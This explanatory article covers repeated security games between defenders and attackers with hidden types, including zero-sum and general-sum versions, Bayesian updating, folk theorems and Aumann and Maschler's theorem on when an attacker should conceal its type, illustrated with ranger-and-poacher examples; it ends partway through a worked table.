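# Repeated simultaneous-move security games: zero-sum and general-sum versions, hidden attacker types and deception

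## What is a repeated security game, and what does each side know?

A repeated security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards to protect every target, and an attacker, who strikes repeatedly, one target at a time. Game theorists use it to study what the defender can learn from past attacks and how the attacker can respond to that learning.

In a simple example, a ranger picks one of two areas of a park to patrol each evening, and a poacher, without knowing the ranger's pick, chooses one of the two to hunt in. Elephants live mostly in the north and wild pigs mostly in the south. Some poachers sell ivory and care more about the north, while others hunt for bushmeat and care more about the south. The ranger does not know which kind of poacher this is, but the location of each attack is a clue. An ivory poacher may therefore have a reason to start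 in the south, because the ranger might mistake the poacher for a bushmeat hunter, move the patrols south, and leave the elephants exposed later. By doing so, the poacher gives up some ivory at first. Most of the theory concerns when this deception is worthwhile and how a ranger who suspects it should patrol.

### The rules

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models a game with N targets and K guards, where K is smaller than N. The game lasts for T rounds, and both sides know T from the start. Before the first round, the attacker is randomly assigned a type, which determines what the attacker gains or loses at each target. The defender knows the possible types and the probability of each, called the defender's prior. Only the attacker learns the actual type, which stays the same throughout the game.

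In each round, the defender places the guards and the attacker picks one target, neither knowing the other's choice. This one-round game is called the stage game. A guard at the attacked target raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's. Each side tries to maximize its expected total payoff over all T rounds. In the ranger's case, N is 2, K is 1, there are two attacker types, and T is the number of nights in the season.

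An attack is myopic if it is best for the current round alone. An attack is deceptive if it is not best for the current round and the attacker chooses it to influence the defender's later play. The ivory poacher's attack in the south on the first night is deceptive in this sense, even though the poacher tells no lie.

In a simultaneous-move game, neither side knows the other's choice for the round when making its own, even if they choose at different times. In the older and more common Stackelberg version, the defender first commits to a set of patrol probabilities, and the attacker studies them before striking. Which version fits depends on how much watching the attacker does. According to the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), poachers and illegal fishers attack often and generally do little surveillance before each attack, which favours a repeated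 game with simultaneous choices. The survey also concludes from these facts that researchers should model such attackers as boundedly rational, meaning that they do not work out their best option exactly. The repeated game assumes an attacker who plans flawlessly over all T rounds, so it fits the timing of these attacks but is a doubtful match for how the attackers make decisions. A real park also has many poachers, and tonight's attack is a poor guide to tomorrow's if a different person makes it.

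### What each side sees

After each round, both sides see where the guards stood and which target the attacker struck. In the zero-sum version of the game, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, and that amount depends on the attacker's type. Suppose a ranger loses 3 when an ivory poacher makes a successful raid in the north, but 1 when a bushmeat hunter does. Seeing the loss would then reveal the attacker's type. *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore withholds all payoffs until the game is over. In the general-sum version, the defender has its own payoffs, which depend only on the target and whether a guard was there. The defender has already seen both, so seeing its payoff would give it no new information.

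The defender in this model cannot observe its own losses, an odd-sounding rule that is much older than security games. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives the example of traders who bargain over an asset and find out only at the end what it was worth. The rule is harder to justify when the defender is a ranger, because a carcass without its tusks is good evidence of what the poacher came for, yet the model shows the defender only the location of the attack.

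The assumption that the defender sees every attack is even further from practice, at least in a forest. In *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018) describe a field test in eastern Cambodia. Teams set 115 dummy snares or lines of snares across 22 one-square-kilometre plots, and two other teams then searched each plot independently. The team leaders had tried to recruit local helpers who had hunted with snares and knew where to look. A single search still found only about 20% of what was there, and 80 of the 115 escaped both teams.

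Rangers are most likely to miss attacks in the places they patrol least, whereas the defender in the model sees every attack. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) explain in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* that a snare proves someone was poaching, but finding nothing means little where rangers hardly walked. A ranger cannot learn from an attack that nobody notices, and a poacher cannot use it to mislead anyone, so learning and deception should both be slower in a real forest than in the model. Full observation is a more plausible assumption at an airport, where an attack is hard to overlook. Xu and colleagues also group their records into three-month periods, roughly how often rangers draw up new patrol plans, so a "round" in a real park may be closer to a season than to a night.

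### Strategies, beliefs and equilibrium

A ranger who patrolled the north every night would leave the south open to poachers, so it is better to choose at random. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over a player's possible actions, and a target's coverage is the probability that the defender protects it in a given round. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with four targets and two guards. The best coverage is one half, one third, one half and two thirds, which adds up to two, the number of guards. At the last target the attacker gains 10 if no guard is there and loses 5 if one is, so with coverage of two thirds the attacker's expected payoff is 10 × 1/3 − 5 × 2/3 = 0. The expected payoff at the other three targets is also zero, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any one of them. Coverage is enough to describe the defender's strategy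 as long as any guard can go to any target. If each guard can protect only certain pairs of targets, some sets of coverage numbers may be impossible to achieve.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available against the other players' strategies. Suppose both areas of the park are worth the same to both sides. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the poacher would rather switch areas if the ranger is in the same one, and the ranger would rather switch if the poacher is in the other. If each tosses a coin to pick an area, neither can do better by changing strategy, because either area gives a one-half chance of an encounter. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics credits John Harsanyi with extending this idea to games of incomplete information, in which players do not know each other's preferences. In a security game with hidden types,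 an equilibrium includes a separate strategy for each type the attacker might be, and the defender's strategy is the best available on average across those types.

In a repeated game, a history is the record of all choices made so far, and a history-dependent strategy gives a player's probabilities after every possible history. For example, a ranger might patrol the north with probability 1/2 on the first night, then with probability 2/3 on the second if the attack came in the north and 1/3 if it came in the south. Such strategies become enormous when written out in full. With two areas and one ranger, each night has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories before the tenth night. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the game always has an equilibrium in which both sides base their choices only on where past attacks occurred and ignore where the guards were, which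 reduces the number of histories to 2⁹, or 512. Ignoring past guard positions doesn't limit what the defender can infer about the attacker's type, because the defender placed the guards without knowing that type.

The defender draws its inferences by Bayes' rule. To update on one attack, take each type's probability before the attack, multiply it by the probability with which that type would have struck that target, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Say the two kinds of poacher are equally likely, the ivory poacher goes north with probability 3/4 and the bushmeat hunter with probability 1/4. After an attack in the north, the ranger's belief that the culprit is an ivory poacher is

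(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

Renault uses the same numbers in an abstract game. A second attack in the north, with the same probabilities, would raise the belief to 9/10. An attack in the south on the first night would instead have lowered it from 1/2 to 1/4. Attacks in the north and south were equally likely that night, so the average of the possible new beliefs is 1/2, the ranger's initial belief. The average always equals the initial belief if the defender updates correctly, so the attacker can control how much the attacks reveal but cannot push the belief in one direction on average over the types. If both kinds of poacher go north equally often, the attack reveals nothing about the type, and the attacker's play is called non-revealing.

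Renault points out that the uninformed player can work out these beliefs only by knowing the informed player's strategy. The ranger needs the figures 3/4 and 1/4, which the record of attacks does not contain. A ranger who uses the wrong figures, for instance by assuming that every attack is myopic, can end up with the wrong belief even if the arithmetic is correct.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires that after each history every player's strategy be a best response from that point on, and that the defender's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. For example, suppose the ranger values both areas equally and enters the last night believing with probability 3/4 that the poacher is after ivory, and each kind of poacher plans to go to its favourite area. The ranger's best response is to guard the north for certain. But then the ivory poacher would meet a patrol there and would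 do better in the south, so these plans cannot be part of an equilibrium.

The words "after each history" matter because a Nash equilibrium can rest on a non-credible threat, which is one that would be foolish to carry out. For example, a ranger might vow to spend every remaining night in the poacher's favourite valley if there is a single attack there, even if that means abandoning the rest of the park. If the vow keeps the poacher out, the ranger never has to carry it out. Chen and colleagues exclude such threats by requiring good play after every history, including those that should never come up. Nguyen and colleagues' definition requires best responses only after histories that do occur, which is weaker than the usual meaning of the term. If the defender sees an attack that no type was supposed to make, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the defender's belief must be specified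 another way.

### Where the model comes from

The theory of hidden types in repeated games began as advice on arms control. In the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating in Geneva over cuts to their nuclear arsenals, and neither knew how many weapons the other had. Robert Aumann recalled in his *Foreword* (2015) to the book *Repeated Games* that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, whether game theory could help. Mathematica assembled a team that included Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Aumann and Michael Maschler, joined later by Richard Stearns, studied whether one side could infer the size of the other's arsenal from its tactics in earlier rounds of talks. The ranger's problem is the same, except that the unknown is a taste for ivory rather than the size of an arsenal. The problem involved unseen payoffs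 from the beginning. According to the summary of the book in which Aumann and his co-authors later collected the work, neither side knew what any given agreement would be worth to it.

The results went into reports to the agency in 1966, 1967 and 1968. Sorin, reviewing the book when it finally came out in 1995, recalled that the reports had been hard to get, although other theorists constantly cited them. By his account, the new model combined the recent theory of repeated games with Harsanyi's recent theory of incomplete information. In its standard form, the game is zero-sum, one player knows which game they are playing, and both see all past actions. The main theorem concerns what the informed player can secure when play continues for a very long time.

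Security games developed separately, as a practical tool for scheduling guards. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that has randomized road checkpoints and canine patrols at the airport since August 2007. Sinha and colleagues list its successors, including IRIS for the US Federal Air Marshals, PROTECT for the Coast Guard, and PAWS for wildlife rangers. These systems developed from the Stackelberg version. As attack records accumulated, researchers began to have the defender learn from them, but most assumed that the attacker played myopically at every step and so would not try to corrupt the data.

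Nguyen, Wang, Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman dropped that assumption in 2019. They kept the targets and guards of the security game, took the hidden type from the older theory, and let the attacker plan over a fixed and usually small number of rounds. Their game is general-sum because the defender has its own payoffs at each target, as in most security games. Chen and colleagues studied this version and a zero-sum version closer to Aumann and Maschler's. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) later studied opponents who base their choices only on how often each action has occurred.

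## How do the zero-sum and general-sum versions differ, and does repetition matter if the attacker is known?

The zero-sum and general-sum versions share the same rules of play and differ in what an attack costs the defender. In both, each target has two payoffs for the attacker: a reward for striking it when no guard is there, and a lower payoff, the penalty, for striking it when one is. The defender likewise gets a reward if a guard is at the attacked target and a lower payoff, its own penalty, if not. Only the attacked target counts, so guards who spend the night elsewhere neither earn nor cost anything. If the defender covers a target with probability c, an attacker who strikes there can expect

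c × (payoff with a guard there) + (1 − c) × (payoff with no guard there).

The same formula with the defender's two payoffs gives the defender's expectation.

In Nguyen and colleagues' general-sum version, the defender's pair of payoffs at each target is the same for every attacker type. In the zero-sum version, it is the attacker's pair with the sign reversed. The zero-sum version is a special case of the general-sum one if there is only one attacker type, but not if two types value the targets differently, because no fixed pair of payoffs can be the negative of both types' pairs.

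A wildlife park is usually closer to the general-sum version, since the death of an elephant harms the park equally no matter which poacher shot it. The zero-sum version suits cases where the damage depends on the intruder's purpose. For example, a burglar seeking trade secrets does more harm at the filing cabinet than one seeking petty cash.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the security games behind deployed systems are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. The two sides can also both prefer one outcome to another, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. For example, both may be better off if the attacker hits an unguarded site that the defender hardly values instead of a sensitive, heavily guarded one.

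### Known and unknown stakes

Suppose a game has two targets and one guard. A type A attacker gains 3 at target 1 and 1 at target 2 if the target is unguarded. A type B attacker gains 1 at target 1 and 3 at target 2. Either type gets 0 if the target is guarded. The two types are equally likely at the start. In the general-sum version, the defender loses 2 if an attack succeeds at either target and nothing if it fails.

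A zero-sum defender who does not know the attacker's type does not know how much it would lose at each target. Suppose that after some rounds it believes with probability 3/4 that it faces type A, and that in the next round either type would choose its target by tossing a coin. The defender would lose an average of 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5 from a successful attack on target 1, but only 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 from one on target 2. It should guard target 1, even though both targets are equally likely to be attacked. A general-sum defender with the same belief would lose 2 from a successful attack on either target, so it has no reason to prefer guarding one over the other.

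In both versions, the defender uses its belief about the attacker's type to predict where the attack will come. A zero-sum defender also uses it to judge how much the attack would hurt. A general-sum defender doesn't need it for that, so if all types behave alike in a given round, it can ignore the type when choosing what to guard in that round.

### One round against a known attacker

Now suppose the defender knows that it faces type A, and that they play only once. Type A's payoffs are:

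| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at target 2 | 3 | 0 |

Let c be the coverage of target 1, which leaves 1 − c for target 2. Type A's expected payoff is 3(1 − c) from attacking target 1 and c from attacking target 2. Both equal 3/4 when c = 3/4. If c were lower, type A could get more than 3/4 at target 1, and if c were higher, it could get more than 3/4 at target 2. Coverage of 3/4 at target 1 and 1/4 at target 2 therefore minimizes the expected payoff type A can get.

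In the zero-sum version, let a be the probability that type A strikes target 1. The defender expects to lose 1 − a if it guards target 1 and 3a if it guards target 2. These losses are equal when a = 1/4, so type A strikes target 1 a quarter of the time and target 2 three quarters of the time, and the defender loses 3/4 on average. This is the value of the game, the average payoff that the attacker can guarantee itself and the defender can prevent it from exceeding.

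Type A mostly attacks target 2, which it values less, because the defender has no reason to favour either target only when the attack probabilities are 1/4 for target 1 and 3/4 for target 2. If type A split its attacks evenly, a guard at target 1 would save the defender 1.5 on average and a guard at target 2 only 0.5, so the defender would always guard target 1. Type A would then collect 1/2 instead of 3/4. It would do better to always attack target 2, but then the defender would want to move the guard there.

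In the general-sum version, the defender loses 2 from a successful attack on either target. It still guards targets 1 and 2 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, because type A's payoffs have not changed. The defender now expects to lose 2(1 − a) if it guards target 1 and 2a if it guards target 2, so type A must attack each target with probability 1/2. Type A still expects to get 3/4, while the defender expects to lose 1.

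Each side's probabilities thus depend on the other side's payoffs. A player randomizes only if its options are equally good, and the opponent's probabilities make them so. Suppose type A's gain at target 1 rises from 3 to 9. In the general-sum version, it still attacks evenly, and only the defender's strategy changes, to guarding target 1 with probability 9/10. A ranger therefore couldn't detect the poacher's higher gain by counting attacks.

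### How general are these results?

Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the link between the two versions holds for any one-round security game in which the attacker strikes a single target and both sides know all the payoffs. They construct a zero-sum counterpart by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's. The two games have the same equilibrium coverage, but the attack probabilities need converting. Each probability in the original game is multiplied by the amount a guard at that target raises the defender's payoff from an attack there, then divided by the amount the guard lowers the attacker's payoff. The results are rescaled to add up to one, which gives the probabilities for the zero-sum game. In the example, the even mix becomes 1/2 × 2/3 and 1/2 × 2/1, or 1/3 and 1, which rescale to 1/4 and 3/4.

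The proof starts with the defender's gain from shifting coverage. Each target contributes the change in its coverage times the probability that it is attacked times what a guard saves there, and the gain is the sum of these terms. The conversion multiplies every term by the same factor, so a shift benefits the defender in the zero-sum game exactly when it does in the original. The attacker has the same payoffs and strikes the same set of targets in both games, so its choices also remain best responses.

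From this Korzhyk and colleagues derive several results, some of which need extra conditions:

| Result | Extra condition |
|---|---|
| Equilibria are interchangeable, and the attacker's payoff is the same in all of them | None |
| Any coverage that is optimal for a defender who commits first is also an equilibrium coverage when both move at once | A guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group |
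| There is only one equilibrium coverage | Any guard can cover any single target, and the attacker's payoff when caught does not equal its equilibrium payoff at any target |
| There is only one equilibrium set of attack probabilities | The conditions for a single coverage hold, and the attacker's payoff when not caught does not equal its equilibrium payoff at any target |

Equilibria are interchangeable if the defender can play its part of one and the attacker its part of another, and the result is still an equilibrium. Many games lack this property. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their own left or both to their own right, but they collide if one steps left and the other right. Because the equilibria of a security game are interchangeable, the defender doesn't have to guess which one the attacker has in mind.

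The example satisfies the conditions for uniqueness, since type A's equilibrium payoff is 3/4 and its possible payoffs are 0, 1 and 3. The condition on caught attackers typically fails when the attacker would strike one target even if it were certain to be guarded. Korzhyk and colleagues give a case with four targets and two guards, in which the attacker still gets 3 at one target under full coverage. The defender can at best limit the attacker's payoff to 3 at every target, and can do so while allocating some of the second guard's time in many different ways.

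The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a game, but the defender's can vary. In another of their games, the attacker gains 2 at target 1 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded. At target 2, it gains 1 if the target is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. The defender has one guard and gets 1 for a catch at target 1, 2 for a catch at target 2 and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, the defender always guards target 1, so the attacker gets 1 at either target. The attacker can always strike target 1, which gives the defender 1, or strike it with probability 2/3 and target 2 otherwise, which gives the defender 2/3 on average. Both are equilibria.

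The agreement between committing first and moving at the same time reassures a defender who cannot tell whether the attacker is watching. Airport checkpoints meet the condition because each covers a single place, but air marshals do not because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. To cover only one leg, the marshal would have to travel as an ordinary passenger on the other and not step in during a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe this. Korzhyk and colleagues tested such cases on random games with ten targets, using 1,000 games for each setting. In fewer than 6% of the games with one attack at a time, the coverage for a defender who commits first was not an equilibrium coverage when both sides move at the same time.

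The agreement fails much more often if the attacker can hit several targets at once. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one guard and the attacker strikes two of three targets. The guard reduces the defender's loss from 11 to 10 at one sensitive target and from 3 to 0 at each of the other two. A defender who commits first places the guard at the sensitive target two thirds of the time to keep the attacker away. When both move at once, the guard cannot deter the attacker and reduces losses more at the other targets, so the defender leaves the sensitive target unguarded and the attacker always hits it.

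Equilibrium coverage may also be poor advice for the defender in the general-sum version. In the example with type A, a defender who covers both targets evenly loses 1 on average, whichever target is attacked. With the equilibrium coverage of 3/4 and 1/4, the defender also loses 1 on average if type A mixes evenly, but 1.5 if type A always attacks target 2. Even coverage therefore gives the same expected loss without the risk of a higher one. It fails to be an equilibrium only because type A would respond by always attacking target 1, and the defender would then want to guard that target more. The zero-sum version avoids this problem because the equilibrium coverage is also the safest. Korzhyk and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a defender should play an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once.

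Korzhyk and colleagues also point out that an attacker who cannot observe the coverage needs to know the defender's payoffs to find its equilibrium mix, an assumption they consider hard to justify in practice. The defender needs only the attacker's payoffs to calculate its own mix. If the attacker's type is hidden, the defender doesn't know those payoffs, so in a general-sum game it may not know where to put the guard even if it knows its own payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues do not treat hidden types.

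### Repeating the game when the defender knows the type

When the defender and type A play the same game for T rounds, repetition makes no difference in the zero-sum version. The defender can use coverage of 3/4 and 1/4 in every round, regardless of past play, and type A cannot average more than 3/4. Type A can also use its one-round probabilities every round and secure an average of 3/4. The value of the repeated game is therefore T × 3/4, or 7.5 for ten rounds. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, calls the zero-sum case trivial for this reason. Three attacks in a row at target 2 should not make the defender change its coverage, because they carry no information about the fourth attack.

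In general-sum games it takes more care to reach the same conclusion, since players might use promises and threats to link the rounds. The standard argument is backward induction. Round T is the last, so after any history both sides must play a one-round equilibrium. If there is only one, they play it whatever happened earlier. In round T − 1, both know that nothing they do will affect round T, so they play the same equilibrium again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Sorin states the result for any game with a single one-round equilibrium payoff. If the players' strategies are best responses after every history, they get that payoff on average, however many times they repeat the game.

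Without that proviso, players could sometimes support other outcomes with threats they would not want to carry out, but such threats do not help in the example. Sorin proves that if every one-round equilibrium gives each player only the lowest payoff the others can hold it to, then every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives each player that same payoff on average. In the example, type A's 3/4 is the lowest payoff the defender can hold it to, and the defender's loss of 1 is the most that type A can force on it, by attacking evenly. Neither can be threatened with anything worse. Under these conditions, only the hidden type can connect one round to the next.

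### When repetition does matter

Backward induction needs a single one-round equilibrium payoff and a last round that both sides can foresee. If there are several equilibria, the players can use the choice among them to reward or punish earlier behaviour. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has equilibria that come close to any average payoffs that are feasible and give each player at least what it can secure on its own. The strategies remain in equilibrium after every history of play.

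*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) restates one of their conditions as a requirement that every player have at least two different payoffs among the one-round equilibria. By Korzhyk and colleagues' result, an attacker in a security game gets the same payoff in every one-round equilibrium, so the 1985 theorem does not apply directly. But Benoît and Krishna also give a weaker condition, due to Smith, under which it is enough that the defender has two different equilibrium payoffs and the attacker gets different payoffs in two one-round outcomes where it plays its best response.

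Korzhyk and colleagues' game in which the defender gets either 1 or 2/3 meets this condition. Suppose the two sides play it five times. In round one, the defender guards target 2, and the attacker gets 2 by striking target 1. In the other four rounds, the defender guards target 1 and the attacker rewards it by always striking there, which gives the defender 4 in total. If the defender guarded target 1 in round one, it would get 1 immediately, but the attacker would then punish it by striking target 1 with probability only 2/3 in each later round. The defender's total would be 1 + 4 × 2/3, or about 3.7, so it does better to leave target 1 open in round one. The attacker is willing to carry out either the reward or the punishment because it gets 1 at both targets in those four rounds. It ends up with 6, compared with 5 from five separate one-round equilibria, even though the defender knew its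 type all along.

The bargain requires the attacker to react to where the guard stood. Nguyen and colleagues compute equilibria in which strategies don't depend on past guard positions, which excludes such bargains.

When the game repeats forever, there is no last round, and bargains become possible even when the one-round equilibrium is unique. Suppose type A again faces a general-sum defender who loses 2 from a successful attack on either target. Type A agrees to attack target 1 every round, and the defender agrees to guard it in two rounds out of three and leave it open in the third. Both do better than in the one-round equilibrium, since type A averages 1 per round instead of 3/4 and the defender loses an average of 2/3 instead of 1. If either breaks the agreement, they return to the one-round equilibrium permanently. Type A could gain 1 by attacking target 2 while the defender guards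 target 1, but it would then get 1/4 less per round on average. The defender could avoid a loss of 2 by guarding target 1 when it was supposed to be open, but would then lose 1/3 more per round on average. If both care enough about future rounds, neither will break the agreement.

This is an instance of the folk theorem. In Sorin's statement, the equilibrium payoffs of an infinitely repeated game are all the feasible payoffs that give every player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the zero-sum version, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the players have nothing to bargain over and the average stays at 3/4.

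The defender and type A cannot sustain their arrangement if they know which round is last. The last time target 1 is due to be open, the defender has no reason to leave it open, and type A, foreseeing this, has no reason to accept being caught in the rounds before. By backward induction, the same happens at every earlier point, even in a game of 1,000 rounds. Yet the most that either side could gain by cheating in such a game is 2 in total, or 0.002 a round. Benoît and Krishna restate a result of Radner's that if players settle for strategies this close to the best, bargains can survive in long finite games too. The conclusion that repetition does not matter therefore depends on players pursuing even tiny gains, which poachers may not do.

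Theorists disagree about whether a finite or an infinite horizon better describes real interactions. Benoît and Krishna report Rubinstein's view that people generally perceive even short games with a known end as if they were infinite. They reject it, partly because experimenters typically see behaviour change near the end, which the infinite model gives little reason to expect. They also show that an infinite horizon is not enough by itself to make cooperation possible. In their example, two players get 2 each if they cooperate and 0 each if neither does, while a player who cheats a cooperating partner gets x and leaves the partner with −3. The game has no last round, but the chance that it continues for another round falls towards one half. Cooperation is impossible if x is 5, even when that chance starts very close to one and falls very slowly, but it becomes possible if x is 4.

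## In the zero-sum game, when should the attacker hide its type?

An attacker can gain more when the defender doesn't know its type, but its attack can reveal that type. In a one-round, zero-sum version of the example with two equally likely types, type A attacks target 1 and type B attacks target 2, because each gains 3 there. Whichever target the defender guards, it stops one type and loses 3 to the other. Its average loss is 1.5, twice the 3/4 it would lose if it knew the attacker's type. If there is a second round, the first attack has already revealed the type, so the attacker can expect only 3/4 in that round.

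The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes the informed player as choosing between a short-run gain that risks exposure and concealing its information to gain more later. Renault illustrates this with a game in which the informed player picks top or bottom and the opponent picks left or right. The two states are equally likely. The informed player earns 1 for top and left in state a, or for bottom and right in state b, and otherwise earns 0. Playing top in state a and bottom in state b earns 1/2 on average in the first round but nothing afterwards, because the opponent then knows which choice to avoid. Ignoring the state and tossing a coin earns only 1/4 on average per round, but does so for as long as the game lasts.

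### What the attacker earns by ignoring its type

If the attacker ignores its type, the defender in effect faces a single attacker with average gains. Let p be the defender's belief that the attacker is type A. A successful attack then costs the defender 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average at target 1, and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p at target 2. Coverage of (1 + 2p)/4 at target 1 makes the two targets equally attractive, and the value of the round is

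u(p) = (1 + 2p)(3 − 2p)/4 = 3/4 + p(1 − p).

This is 3/4 when the defender is sure of the type and rises to 1 when the two types are equally likely. In Renault's game, the corresponding formula is p(1 − p), so the two curves have the same shape.

The attacker can sometimes earn more than u(p) by partly revealing its type once and ignoring its type from then on. Suppose that in another game the defender starts with a belief of 1/2 that the attacker is type A, and u is higher at 1/4 and 3/4 than at 1/2. If type A gives a signal with probability 3/4 and type B gives it with probability 1/4, the belief moves to 3/4 or 1/4 equally often, as the ranger's did after one attack. The attacker then earns the average of u(3/4) and u(1/4), which is more than u(1/2).

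Aumann and Maschler proved that the attacker can produce any set of beliefs in this way, as long as their average, weighted by the signals' probabilities, equals the defender's initial belief (the splitting lemma). For a signal to have overall probability w, each type must draw it with probability w × (the defender's belief in that type after the signal) ÷ (the belief before it). In the case above, type A draws the signal with probability 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4.

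The most the attacker can earn by splitting the belief and then ignoring its type is the concave closure of u, written Cav u. This is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The graph of Cav u follows a string pulled tight over the top of u's graph. Splitting the belief helps the attacker only where the string runs above the curve, and there the attacker should split it between the two nearest points on either side where the string touches the curve.

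### Aumann and Maschler's theorem

Let v_T(p) be the attacker's average payoff per round in a game of T rounds when both sides play optimally. Aumann and Maschler's theorem, in the form given by Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, is

Cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ Cav u(p) + C/√T,

where C depends on the payoffs and the prior but not on the number of rounds. In a long game, then, the attacker can do little better than reveal the right amount at the start and ignore its type afterwards. Renault adds that v_T never rises as T grows, so the advantage of the secret per round can only shrink as the game gets longer.

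Tomala's argument for the left-hand inequality shows that the attacker earns at least Cav u from the first round on, even though it must signal through its play. If the attacker could announce the signal before round one, it would earn Cav u in every round by ignoring its type and playing the best mix for the belief the signal produces. If it instead draws the signal in private and plays the same way, the defender has less information. This cannot help the defender, so the attacker still earns at least Cav u in every round.

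The right-hand inequality holds because the defender's belief can move only a limited amount. The minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games lets the proof assume that the defender knows the attacker's strategy. After every attack, the defender updates its belief and uses the coverage that would be best if the attacker ignored its type in the next round. The attacker can earn more than u at the current belief only if the two types attack with different probabilities, and any such difference moves the belief. Renault shows that the expected movement of the belief in a round equals the average distance between each type's attack probabilities and the overall ones. The extra payoff in that round is at most this expected movement times M, the largest payoff in the game.

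The defender's belief in each round is the average of its possible beliefs in the next round, so the expected squares of its changes sum to at most p(1 − p) over the whole game. This bound is 1/4 when p = 1/2. A belief that moves by the same amount every round therefore cannot move by more than 1/(2√T) per round, which is 0.05 in a game of 100 rounds. The rest of the attacker's payoff is an average of u over the defender's successive beliefs, which cannot exceed Cav u at the prior because Cav u is concave.

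For the running example at even odds, these steps bound the attacker's earnings per round by 1 + 3/√T, which is 1.3 over 100 rounds and 1.1 over 900. The bound is far from tight in short games. At four rounds it is 2.5, while the true value is about 1.16.

### A defence that needs no knowledge of the attacker's strategy

A real defender does not know the attacker's strategy, so it cannot calculate the beliefs used in this argument. Renault describes a crude workaround for a game with no end, in which the defender plays an optimal strategy for a T-round game, then forgets everything and starts again. This holds the attacker to an average of v_T per round. Sorin describes a variant in which the defender plays optimally for a one-round game, then a two-round game, then a three-round game, and so on, which brings the attacker's average down to the limit of v_T.

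Aumann and Maschler's solution uses approachability, a method David Blackwell published in 1956. The defender uses the record of guard positions and attacks to track the average amount each type would have gained, and tries to keep both averages below fixed ceilings. To find the ceilings, draw a straight line that touches Cav u at the prior. Its height at p = 1 is the ceiling for type A, and its height at p = 0 is the ceiling for type B. In the example, the line is flat at even odds, so both ceilings are 1. If the prior for type A were 3/4, the ceilings would be 13/16 for type A and 21/16 for type B.

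Suppose that in ten rounds at even odds, four attacks have succeeded at target 1 and three at target 2. Type A would have averaged (4 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10 = 1.5 and type B (4 × 1 + 3 × 3)/10 = 1.3, which are 0.5 and 0.3 above the ceiling. The defender weights the types in proportion to these excesses, giving 5/8 to type A and 3/8 to type B. In the next round it plays as if its belief in type A were 5/8, so it covers target 1 with probability 9/16. If only one type's average is above its ceiling, that type gets all the weight. If neither is, the defender can play any strategy.

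The defender computes the weights, which resemble a belief, from the score without assuming anything about how either type behaves. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the expected excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√T against any attacker, including one that bluffs. The attacker therefore cannot mislead this defender into losing more than 1 per round in the long run.

### The example over two rounds

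In the running example, u is concave, so Cav u equals u and the type stays hidden in the long run. In a short game, the attacker must weigh the benefit of hiding against the extra payoff from acting on its type.

Suppose there are two rounds, and in round one each type attacks its favourite target with probability q and the other target with probability 1 − q. Whichever target the defender guards, it loses 1/2 + q on average in that round. Afterwards it believes with probability q that the target just attacked is the attacker's favourite. If q is at least 1/2, the attacker then gains 3/4 × (3 − 2q) on average in the last round. Raising q by 0.1 therefore increases the attacker's gain by 0.1 in round one but reduces it by 0.15 in round two. The attacker should set q to 1/2, which reveals nothing, and attack its favourite target in the last round, when the defender has no later round in which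 to use the information. Its total is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, or 1.25 per round, compared with 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 for a type that reveals itself in round one.

The attack in round one tells the defender nothing, so its belief stays at 1/2. One might expect it to cover both targets evenly in round two, as it did in round one. But type A would then have no reason to hold back, as the first row of this table shows:

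| Round-two coverage of the target attacked in round one | Type A's total if it starts at target 1 | Type A's total if it starts at target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 | 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 |

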